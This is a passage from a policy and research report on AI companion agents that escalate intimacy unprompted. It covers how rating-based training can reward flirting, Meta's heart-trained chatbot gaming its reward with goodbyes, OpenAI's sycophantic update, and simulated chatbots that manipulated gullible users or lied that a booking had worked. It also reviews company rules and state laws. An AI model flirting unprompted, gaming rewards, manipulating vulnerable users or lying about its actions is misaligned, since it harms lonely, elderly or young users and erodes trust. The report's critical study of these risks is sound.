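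A better default is for an agent never to propose or accept a real-world meeting with itself, and always to say that it is a program when someone sincerely asks. This covers all 10,000 people at risk without requiring anyone to prove that they are thinking clearly. Users who enjoy a fictional rendezvous have to set up the story first, which is a minor inconvenience. A detector could still supplement this default, for example by prompting the agent to suggest that a confused user talk to his wife before he goes anywhere.

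Two senators on the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) raised the problem in letters to AI companies that July. They cited Wongbandue's death and wrote that age-related cognitive changes appear to make older adults more susceptible to confusion and deception. They asked how companies allow for cognitive impairment, whether they check that older users can tell AI from human responses, and whether they offer ways to alert relatives or carers. Alerts might have helped Wongbandue's family, who didn't know whom he was meeting. But alerts expose an adult's private conversations and work only if a problem is detected. According to the letters, AI use among older adults rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, so more people will encounter these agents before anyone has developed reliable checks.

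### Suggesting that the user see other people

Suggesting that a user ask her sister to lunch is also a relational step by the test in section 1, because it gives her something to do outside the chat. But it makes her relationship with the agent less exclusive. Her sister can hug her, notice that she has lost weight and drive her to a doctor. An agent may therefore suggest such a lunch unprompted, particularly if the user has said she is lonely.

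Human company can also reduce a user's reliance on an agent. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes Kashmir Hill's New York Times reporting on Ayrin, a woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, though she still paid $200 a month for it, and she realised she had feelings for one of her new friends. She also told her husband that she wanted a divorce. Her case doesn't show whether a suggestion from an agent would have had the same effect.

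If the agent suggests a choir that closed two years ago, a shy person may end up standing outside a locked hall, so the agent should check a current listing or give her the organiser's number. It should not suggest that she see a relative she has said she fears. If she says she would rather stay in tonight, the agent should drop the subject and keep her company.

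## How ratings and engagement can reward unrequested escalation

If a company trains an agent on warm responses from users who enjoy flirting, the agent may start flirting with people who never asked for it. Researchers have good evidence for parts of this process, but nobody seems to have tested all of it.

### From one heart to everyone's agent

Suppose an agent calls a user "darling" and she taps a heart. If enough users do the same, the reward model gives "darling" a higher score, and training makes the agent more likely to say it to everyone. People who dislike it ignore it or delete the app, and neither response lowers the reward.

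Heart reactions can badly misrepresent what users want. In an invented example, ordinary replies get a heart 0.1% of the time. When the agent flirts, a tenth of users love it, and the rest would rather it didn't.

| Users | Share of users | Hearts for ordinary replies | Hearts for flirtatious replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy the flirting | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Would rather it stopped | 90% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
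| Average | | 0.1% | 0.245% |

The average for flirtatious replies is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.245%

Flirting more than doubles the reward, even though it serves nine in ten users worse. Users can't give fewer than zero hearts, so the majority's dislike can't cancel out the minority's hearts. Even if the majority never gave a flirtatious reply a heart, such replies would still receive hearts 0.2% of the time on average. At these rates, flirtatious replies earn more hearts than ordinary ones once 2.6% of users enjoy them.

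When unhappy users leave, the average rises further. If half of the majority delete the app, the users who enjoy flirting make up 18% of those who remain, and flirtatious replies get hearts 0.40% of the time. A company that looked only at hearts per reply would conclude that people liked its agent more than before. A thumbs-down button helps only if people press it, and the programming students in Chen and colleagues' study seldom rejected suggestions, even from an assistant that annoyed them.

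The agent could raise the average further, to 0.29%, by flirting only with people who enjoy it, so training also favours telling users apart. This may not solve the problem, because the agent would be learning who gives hearts, and some people may give hearts to things that are bad for them.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta has trained a general assistant in much this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people gave to the Meta AI chatbot's replies as a training signal. About 0.1% of replies got a heart. The hearts clustered in "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when a conversation was ending happily.

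Han and colleagues built a reward model called P[Love], which estimates the probability that a user will give a reply a heart. They trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, P[Love] scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

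They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to come back. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't mean that earning a heart makes someone return.

The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

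| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score of the version with the most weight on hearts fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version, so Han and colleagues are too generous to it when they report more hearts with helpfulness and safety maintained. P[Love] also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. Training on hearts may therefore make an agent more willing to go along with a romance as well as more likely to start one.

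The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. One reply that P[Love] scored highly ended with "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, since people gave hearts at the end of conversations. The version with the most weight on hearts overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without providing what it was meant to measure.

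The goodbyes are the best evidence that training can spread a behaviour far beyond the people who rewarded it. Per million replies, the version with the most weight on hearts received about 280 more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and "bye" appeared in about 20,800 more of its replies. Even if goodbyes accounted for all the extra hearts, there were about 74 extra goodbyes for each one. In the invented example, flirting has a slightly larger advantage over ordinary replies than goodbyes had in Meta's data.

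Flirting might still spread less than goodbyes did, because a safety reward could penalize it. Han and colleagues did not report how often the chatbot flirted or who first made a conversation intimate. The extra hearts in role-play could have come from users who started a romance themselves and liked the warmer replies.

### Longer conversations and return visits

Hearts rewarded Meta's chatbot for ending conversations, but rewarding longer conversations will teach a chatbot to prolong them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach on Chai, an app whose agents play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In the simplest version of the method, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. A flirtatious reply would therefore count as engaging even if the user answered "please stop".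 The same rule would have rewarded Billie's messages when Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real.

Chai's model wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The best version of this method made conversations up to 70% longer. In another test, Irvine and colleagues compared three rewards over thirty days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
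|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Most users came back for different reasons than the ones that kept them talking. Asking for a different reply is one of the few ways users can show that they disliked something, and when Chai's method counted these requests, the gain in retention (the share of users who return) more than doubled. So a company that wants people to come back has some commercial reason to take dislikes into account. But the method only chose among replies that the model would have written anyway, so the results don't show what happens when a company trains the model itself on these signals.

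Meta has trained the characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. The main reward came from trained annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. User signals played a smaller part. To select training examples, the team used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Of the eight versions tested after the public launch, seven increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure called depth.

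Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all during the test week, so it excludes anyone who never came back that week. Suppose five people chat for an hour a week and five for 20 minutes, an average of 40 minutes. If the second five leave because the characters flirt too much, the average rises to 60 minutes, though nobody is talking more. Nie and colleagues also measured breadth, the share of days on which people were active, which would fall in this example. A company needs to look at both, and a week is too short to detect the loss of people who put up with advances for a month before leaving.

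Nie and colleagues let the model send an image without the user asking, whenever it judged that one would enrich the conversation. The version that introduced this feature raised breadth by 2.1%, though it also included other improvements. This is evidence that an agent's unrequested initiative can increase engagement, but an unrequested picture need not be intimate. The team also chose to add the feature, so it did not emerge from training.

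The reward model trained on user traffic preferred the replies of the team's twelfth version to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but depth fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep that preference rate below 65%. This limit protects engagement from a misleading reward model, but it would not protect users from a flirtation that really did increase engagement.

Neither company measured how romance affected these numbers. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted longer after romantic messages, but that is only a correlation.

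### Warmth that people like at first

The process starts when users react well to intimacy they did not request. The best evidence for this is the month-long randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, described in section 4. After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because participants had tired somewhat of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. They never found the warmer versions more helpful.

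A company that collects ratings from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm agent later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on such early ratings may explain why models have become more social. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The trend fits their explanation, but it could also have arisen because companies chose to make their models friendlier.

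Measuring return visits would not correct the error. For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while enjoyment fell, so they might keep coming back to something they liked less each week. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm agent instead of a cold one, one more shows this pattern.

The trial also suggests that ratings may not always favour escalation. Participants liked moderately warm versions best and rated the warmest ones lower. But everyone rated their agent on a full scale, so people who found it cloying could lower the average, whereas with hearts they would just not have tapped.

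### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

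OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the model. Four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation carried by Khaleej Times, said people were more likely to return daily to this version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going.

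This case shows that a general assistant can get worse in ways that please its users, and that a company can release it because users like it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also described flattery rather than romance. One of Micky Small's two false appointments fell while the update was live, but the other came after OpenAI withdrew it.

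### Learning which users to target

An agent that learns to tell users apart may behave well with nearly everyone and badly with a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

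The model behaved almost entirely safely in this setting before training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging gameable users to go ahead. It did so even when they made up only 2% of users, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. The users' background descriptions implied who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when Williams and colleagues removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible.

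A companion chatbot could similarly learn to declare love only to lonely people. It could identify them easily, since they often tell it they are lonely. They would rate it highly, and someone who tried the app for an afternoon might never see the behaviour.

In the therapy setting, the chatbot was mostly going along with a temptation the user had raised. Another setting, in which users asked a chatbot to book a trip and the booking tool failed, comes closer to unrequested initiative. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to lie that the booking had worked. When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from its training data, it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. No user had asked for this advice, but training on ratings taught the chatbot to offer it because doing so avoided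 a bad rating.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many real users are like them.

### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments measured unrequested escalation as an outcome of training.

| Link in the process | Best evidence | What is missing |
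|---|---|---|
| Some users like unrequested intimacy | Kirk and colleagues' first-session ratings | Ratings of unrequested flirting or declarations of love |
| A reward model learns what they like | Han and colleagues' P[Love] | Whether it scores a requested "I love you" differently from an unprompted one |
| Training spreads the behaviour | The goodbyes at Meta | The same count for romantic replies |
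| Unhappy users stay silent or leave | About 99.9% of Meta's replies got no heart | How many people left after an advance |

Flirting could plausibly spread as goodbyes did, since the same kind of training would apply to both. But a reward for safety or helpfulness might stop it, and we don't know how large the effect would be.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model, one with user signals and one without, and giving both the same neutral persona. People who had not asked for romance would talk to one copy or the other for several weeks. Readers who did not know which copy was which would then find the first intimate step in each conversation and mark whether the user or the model took it. Meta could run a rough version by giving the same conversations to the three chatbots it has already trained and counting their romantic replies.

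### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Agents may flirt because their pretraining included so many love stories. Chai's developers added to this influence by training their model further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Sydney declared its love to Kevin Roose when the product was new, so heart ratings from the public probably hadn't taught it to. Fiction explains where an agent learns romantic language, but nearly all models learn from it, so it doesn't explain why one version of a product flirts more than another.

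Personas explain some of that difference. When one of Kieserman and colleagues asked a Character.AI character how old it was, it replied "no old for you" and the conversation quickly took on intimate undertones. They also describe a character set-up that established only that the user had roommates and what the roommates' sexuality was. A model could reasonably continue that set-up as a romance without having been rewarded for it. Personas are a less convincing explanation when someone has asked a general assistant for an essay, unless earlier conversations had given it a character to play.

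Companies also design escalation on purpose. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) reports that Replika prompted users to upgrade to "more advanced relationship tiers". These prompts, and the blurred images that led to a payment page, make design the most likely explanation for many of Replika's advances. Design can also have unintended effects. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's new voice mode to sigh and pause for breath. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how the voice became so flirtatious in a live demonstration in 2024 that OpenAI cut the sound.

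These causes can work together. The model learns a line from fiction, a persona makes the agent likely to use it, and training on ratings affects whether it becomes more common. A company can separate the effect of ratings from the other two by testing the same persona on the model before and after training on user signals. If the agent flirted just as often before that training, the ratings did not cause the flirting, and changing the reward may do little to stop it. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the cases that Chen and Hiniker collected, because only the companies have the earlier versions.

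### Changing what training rewards

The most direct remedy is to record who started each step. A company could label intimate replies with the degrees of prompting in section 1 and ignore hearts for unprompted steps. A user who asked for a romance could still reward the agent for playing it well. But a person or a model has to apply the labels, and Moore and colleagues' labelling model could hardly recognise a chatbot's claims of friendship, though it did much better with romance. Labelling each reply separately would also miss an agent that gets slightly warmer with each one until the user makes the declaration herself.

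A company could subtract a penalty for every unprompted step instead of ignoring such hearts. In the invented example, if a heart is worth 1, flirting with everyone gains an average of 0.00145 per reply, so any larger penalty would stop it. But flirting gains 0.019 per reply among the users who enjoy it. If the agent can recognise these users, the penalty has to be 13 times as large, and twice that if the labels catch only half of the unprompted steps. A penalty that large would also apply to every friendly remark mislabelled as an advance, so the agent might turn cold. A penalty can also encourage subtler behaviour, as when the booking chatbot stopped lying and began to talk about the weather.

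Scoring results separately for different groups of users would reveal effects that don't show in the average. In the example, hearts from the majority fall by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a company would need about 47,000 replies to that group from each version, which is few for a company of Meta's size. It could group users by whether they had ever started a romance themselves, or by the relationship they chose at sign-up.

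Reporting results by group does not help the people Williams and colleagues worried about. Gameable users give high ratings to the replies that harm them, so their group would appear the most satisfied. People who have left would be missing from the results unless the company kept counting them.

Asking users for ratings later could correct for behavior that pleases them only at first. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *RLHS* (2025) tested a version of this idea that doesn't require waiting, in which evaluators saw simulated outcomes of the advice before rating it. Models trained on these ratings served users better in three consultancy tasks than models trained on immediate ratings.

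Simulating how a romance will turn out is much harder than simulating whether a piece of advice worked. *RLHS* cautions that a simple simulation may fail when consequences unfold over many stages. If real users instead rate the agent after a month of courtship, the courtship may have changed what they want. And if the delayed signal is only whether the user came back, the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the agent more while liking it less will count as successes.

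A company could also combine many signals so that no single one dominates. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Their model predicts 39 things a user might do next, such as gaining an insight, complaining or returning days later. In tests with simulated users, rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the full combination's improvement in predicted retention. But the users wrote shorter messages, and they showed less distress, apparently because they were telling the chatbot less.

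A broader combination of 26 signals avoided this in the simulations. In a live test, a chatbot trained on the combination the company chose improved both retention and signs that users were making progress. This is encouraging, particularly since the team looked for possible harms from each reward before exposing real users to it. But all 39 signals measure what the user does, so none shows whether the agent or the user made the conversation more intimate.

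### Testing whole conversations

A benchmark can test a trained agent's behaviour before release, whatever caused it. *INTIMA* has 368 messages covering 31 kinds of companionship-seeking, and scores whether the agent's reply encourages companionship or sets a boundary. In one message, the user tells the agent that it is the only one who truly understands her. Each test is a single message in which the user is already seeking companionship, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent would escalate the relationship unprompted.

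Tests that run over several turns catch behaviour that single-message tests miss. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AnthroBench, which looked for 14 human-like behaviours in five-turn conversations. For nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. *CoMPASS* itself follows an agent through a conversation, but there, too, the user leads the escalation, so an agent could pass by responding well and still declare its love to someone who had only asked an unrelated question.

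In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) controlled what the user revealed at each turn. They found that models can answer equally personal messages differently depending on how much the user disclosed earlier, and that the difference tends to last for several turns after the user returns to small talk. For several behaviours, models differed from human supporters most consistently when the user began to disclose less. Companies should therefore include tests in which users become more reserved, because an agent that does well while someone is opening up may fail to detect when she stops.

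In one of Kwok and colleagues' scripts, the user keeps to superficial topics throughout. A much longer version could test for unprompted escalation, since the user would do nothing to invite intimacy and the agent would have to initiate any romantic step. The simulated users would also have to differ in ways that an agent might exploit, such as how lonely they seem. Williams and colleagues' most harmful models often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety data to the training improved some scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

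If an agent targets 2% of users, a test with 100 randomly chosen simulated users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the test includes two, they will barely change the average score. Companies should therefore test the agent with many simulated users who resemble likely targets, and read the worst conversations as well as checking the average.

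## What company rules and laws require

A rule can restrict what a conversational agent says, such as by banning erotica even when a user asks for it, or only what it starts, such as by letting it flirt only after the user does. Most rules from companies and lawmakers restrict content, require notice that the agent is an AI, or protect minors. Few stop an agent from starting a romance with an adult, and it is hard to find one that mentions proposals to meet.

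### OpenAI's rule against flirting first

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has the clearest rule about initiative. A section called "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, forbids the assistant from "initiating undue emotional familiarity or proactive flirtation".

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he is feeling a little lonely tonight. The assistant may say it is sorry, offer to talk and ask what would help, but it must not say that it wishes it could hold him or that he is special to it. His remark is at most a hint on the scale in section 1, and OpenAI doesn't accept a hint as a reason for the assistant to get closer.

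Another example restricts the assistant even when the user takes the initiative. The user says she is developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks if that is okay. The assistant may answer warmly that it is, as long as the feelings don't harm her other relationships. It may not reply that it feels a special connection too and sees her as others never could. OpenAI objects that this reply both mirrors her emotion and suggests an exclusive bond, so it is unclear whether the assistant could return her affection without suggesting exclusivity.

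The section also covers some of the isolation described in section 6. If a user wants to stop talking to all his friends, the assistant shouldn't encourage him to rely on it instead. More broadly, it may not engage in any relationship that undermines someone's capacity or desire for relationships with other people.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, nobody can override a rule at the top level, called root, in any conversation. "Respect real-world ties" is a root rule. Taken literally, a developer who builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't tell the agent to flirt first, and an adult user can't turn that behaviour on. But "undue" and "proactive" are open to interpretation, and the first flirtatious line from an openly flirtatious persona that the user chose may not be undue or proactive.

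OpenAI's rule on erotica, by contrast, restricts only content. A user who asks for a steamy story about two people on a train has plainly taken the initiative, and may have the story without explicit detail. OpenAI ranks this rule one level below root, and wrote in October 2025 that it was exploring how to let adults have erotica. Its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions list no change to the rule against flirting first.

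### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17 used to depend on who started a romance, but now they rule romance out. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles under which the model takes extra care with romantic role-play and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* set stricter rules, under which ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* that it shouldn't call itself a friend either.

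A teenager who writes "I love you" should therefore get a kind but not romantic answer. The rules on secrecy are narrower: they cover efforts to conceal harm, and in their example of a request to keep a secret, the teenager makes the request. An agent that proposed hiding an apparently harmless friendship from a teenager's parents would not clearly break these rules, although it would probably break the rule against encouraging dependence.

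These protections work only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers. Its system estimates users' ages, and the company says it will apply the teenage rules when it is unsure. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said how accurate the estimates are. If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the ban on romance won't protect her, but a rule about initiative for adults would still bar ChatGPT from flirting with her first. This is one reason to keep such a rule.

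Some campaigners think stricter rules are the wrong remedy. Jim Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, thinks companions are unsafe for all children. Jonas argues that teenagers will use AI anyway, and that without a version built for them they will use a less safe one. The two may be talking about different products, since a homework assistant that avoids romance is hardly a companion in Steyer's sense. Their disagreement matters more for an app whose whole appeal is a relationship. Character.AI came closer to Steyer's view when it announced it would remove open-ended chat for minors.

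These documents all describe what OpenAI intends, but a model can still break the rules. *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So, 2026) reports that Meetali Jain, director of the legal group Tech Justice Law, objects that OpenAI can't be held to its word if it polices itself. She is right that a company can quietly rewrite or ignore its own rules. But published rules at least give outsiders something to test the product against, which Meta's users did not have.

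### What replaced Meta's standards

Meta's rules for its chatbots became public only because Reuters obtained them. Horwitz reported in August 2025 that "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable behaviour for the staff and contractors who trained the chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations and gave sample lines. It did not restrict them from claiming to be real or proposing to meet users.

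Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romance with children and called them erroneous. It kept the provisions that allowed romantic role-play with adults.

Meta then announced what it called temporary measures for teenagers. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the company would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and would keep minors away from characters that other users had designed for sexual role-play. Later that autumn, Business Insider reported on revised guidelines for the chatbots. According to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), which relays that report, the guidelines bar minors from romantic role-play, flirtation and intimate expression with a chatbot, regardless of who starts it.

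This is a complete reversal for children. But neither account mentions new limits on what Meta's chatbots may initiate with adults, on their claims to be real, or on their invitations to meet. Rules for minors would not have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76.

Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, sent to Mark Zuckerberg in September 2025, asks how Meta approved the standards and how it used them in developing chatbots. It also asks for Meta's policy on romantic conversations with minors. These are sensible questions, but Wongbandue's family asked why a chatbot could invite anyone to visit it.

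### Other companies

Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants for Claude, says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a persona. If Billie had followed such a rule, it would have had to tell Wongbandue the truth when he asked whether it was real. The constitution also says people should return to Claude for the reasons they return to a trusted person who cares about them, not out of compulsion. That principle concerns what keeps users coming back, so it bears only indirectly on who may propose a romance.

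Small companies have less capacity to enforce rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes AICHIKI, a role-play app that Rudolf Fancsiki runs from Romania with his wife. The couple read flagged content themselves. They raised the app's minimum age from 13 to 16 and now require every character to be at least 16. Neither change limits what a character may start with a 16-year-old user.

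Fancsiki says that a developer who is only after money drops all guardrails, and that stronger age checks would drive users away. If he is right about age checks, an app that checks ages carefully will lose some users to apps that don't. A law that applies to every app would reduce that disadvantage.

### Twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

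All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, the notice must appear at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. These notices don't limit what the agent can initiate. Washington also requires companies to prevent chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user, which is more useful against false invitations. Several other states have this rule only for minors.

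Every state except New York and Rhode Island gives minors further protection. The details vary, but companies generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, avoid rewards that prolong use, and prevent emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. This last requirement comes close to a rule about initiative, because discouraging a child is something the agent does. It would apply to the art teacher in section 6 if his demand for secrecy kept a 12-year-old from telling an adult about him.

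Washington's House Bill 2225 bans specific manipulative techniques, including prompting a minor to return for emotional support, mimicking a romantic partnership, and encouraging minors to withhold information from their parents. The first ban restricts what an agent can initiate, because a child who has left the app hasn't asked for a message. The ban on mimicking a romantic partnership applies even if the child asks for one.

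California's SB 243 is much narrower on this point. Its specific limits on content for minors cover sexually explicit images and telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A character that declared eternal love to a 13-year-old without mentioning sex would not obviously breach them.

Tobey and colleagues explain that a company in Connecticut may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The company can't defend itself by showing that the child started the conversation, because the test is what the bot could do. Where the law instead requires "reasonable measures", an agent could make an occasional advance to a child without its company having broken the law, if the company had properly tried to prevent it.

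The laws also differ in which products they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Most of the others cover only bots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several interactions. Companies may argue that the narrower laws don't apply to general assistants, although six of Chen and Hiniker's sixteen participants had a romance with a general assistant.

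### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's attorney general has since proposed rules that spell out what the state's law requires. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) sets out the purpose of each rule. The department published the proposals on 11 August 2026 and invited comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules would take effect with the law on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

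When the user is a minor, companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response" that feigns emotional dependence or distances the child from people who support them offline. If "optimizing" covers training, a company whose model became clingier after being rewarded for heart reactions might have to change the reward as well as filter the messages. Companies would no doubt argue that the word refers only to individual responses.

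The word "response" could also be read to exclude messages a companion sends unprompted, such as "I'm lonely without you" to a child who closed the app yesterday. A regulator would probably still count these messages, since otherwise the agent would face stricter limits when answering than when speaking first. The final rules could remove the doubt by saying "message" instead.

Two other proposals could help when users and agents make plans to meet. One allows companies to improve their notices by testing whether users still know they are talking to an AI. Meta might have learned from such a test that a warning at the top of a chat soon disappears from view. The other proposal covers agents that pose as doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals, and distinguishes role-play from false representation based on what a reasonable user would believe.

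Lawmakers could apply the same test to invitations. A reasonable user who has set up a detective story doesn't expect to meet anyone at the docks, while one who is told "I'm real, here is my address" might expect to meet someone there. But Wongbandue was confused after a stroke, and a company could argue that a reasonable user would have known better. The standard for invitations should therefore account for the users a company can expect to have, including people who are old, ill or very young.

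### Federal, Chinese and European rules

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry gathers information and sets no limits on what an agent may do. The GUARD Act, a bill that senators introduced that October, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Under the bill, as under Connecticut's law, it would not matter whether the chatbot or the child started a romance.

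State officials have meanwhile sued under existing laws. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that other plaintiffs could use Florida's suit against OpenAI as a model, and that lawmakers could use it to identify behaviour they might prohibit. But a suit usually follows an injury, and a company can't easily tell from an allegation what its agent is allowed to do.

China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social interaction or inducing dependence, and it prohibited false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour. The clause on false promises fits Billie's case well, because "I'll leave my door unlocked for you" was a false promise that led a man to pack a suitcase. The clause protects adults, and it applies whether the user or the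 agent first suggested the meeting.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. These bans protect adults too, and could cover an agent that lures someone to a meeting. They are much less likely to cover an ordinary unrequested declaration of love, because a regulator would have to show significant harm. Whether loneliness counts as a social situation is also debatable. The Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

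### The three steps compared

| Step | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | OpenAI and Meta rule out romance, whoever starts it. Most of the state laws target sexual content, and Washington's also targets romance. | OpenAI forbids flirting first. Meta allowed romantic role-play in August 2025. The state laws' extra protections don't apply. |
| Secrecy | OpenAI forbids helping to conceal harm. Most of the state laws target manipulation that keeps children from seeking adults' help. | OpenAI forbids turning users away from other people. The state laws' extra protections don't apply. |
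| Plans to meet | Companies must disclose that the agent is an AI. Several states forbid it to claim to be human. | Companies must disclose that the agent is an AI. Washington forbids express claims to be human. |

The largest gap is in the last row. Tobey and colleagues do not include a ban on proposing a meeting in their list of the state laws' main requirements, so an agent could obey a disclosure rule and still suggest meeting at a café. In Washington, an agent that never claimed to be human could write "I'll be at the bar at eight" and let the user infer that it is a person. The default suggested in section 7, that an agent never proposes or accepts a real-world meeting with itself, would close this gap.

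The lack of rules on agents encouraging adults to keep secrets is harder to fix by law. An agent may have good reason to advise a woman to hide her plans from a violent husband, and a legislature would struggle to write an exception that covered only cases like hers. A company can handle such cases better, because it can give its model dozens of examples and revise them when the model makes mistakes.

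### Free expression

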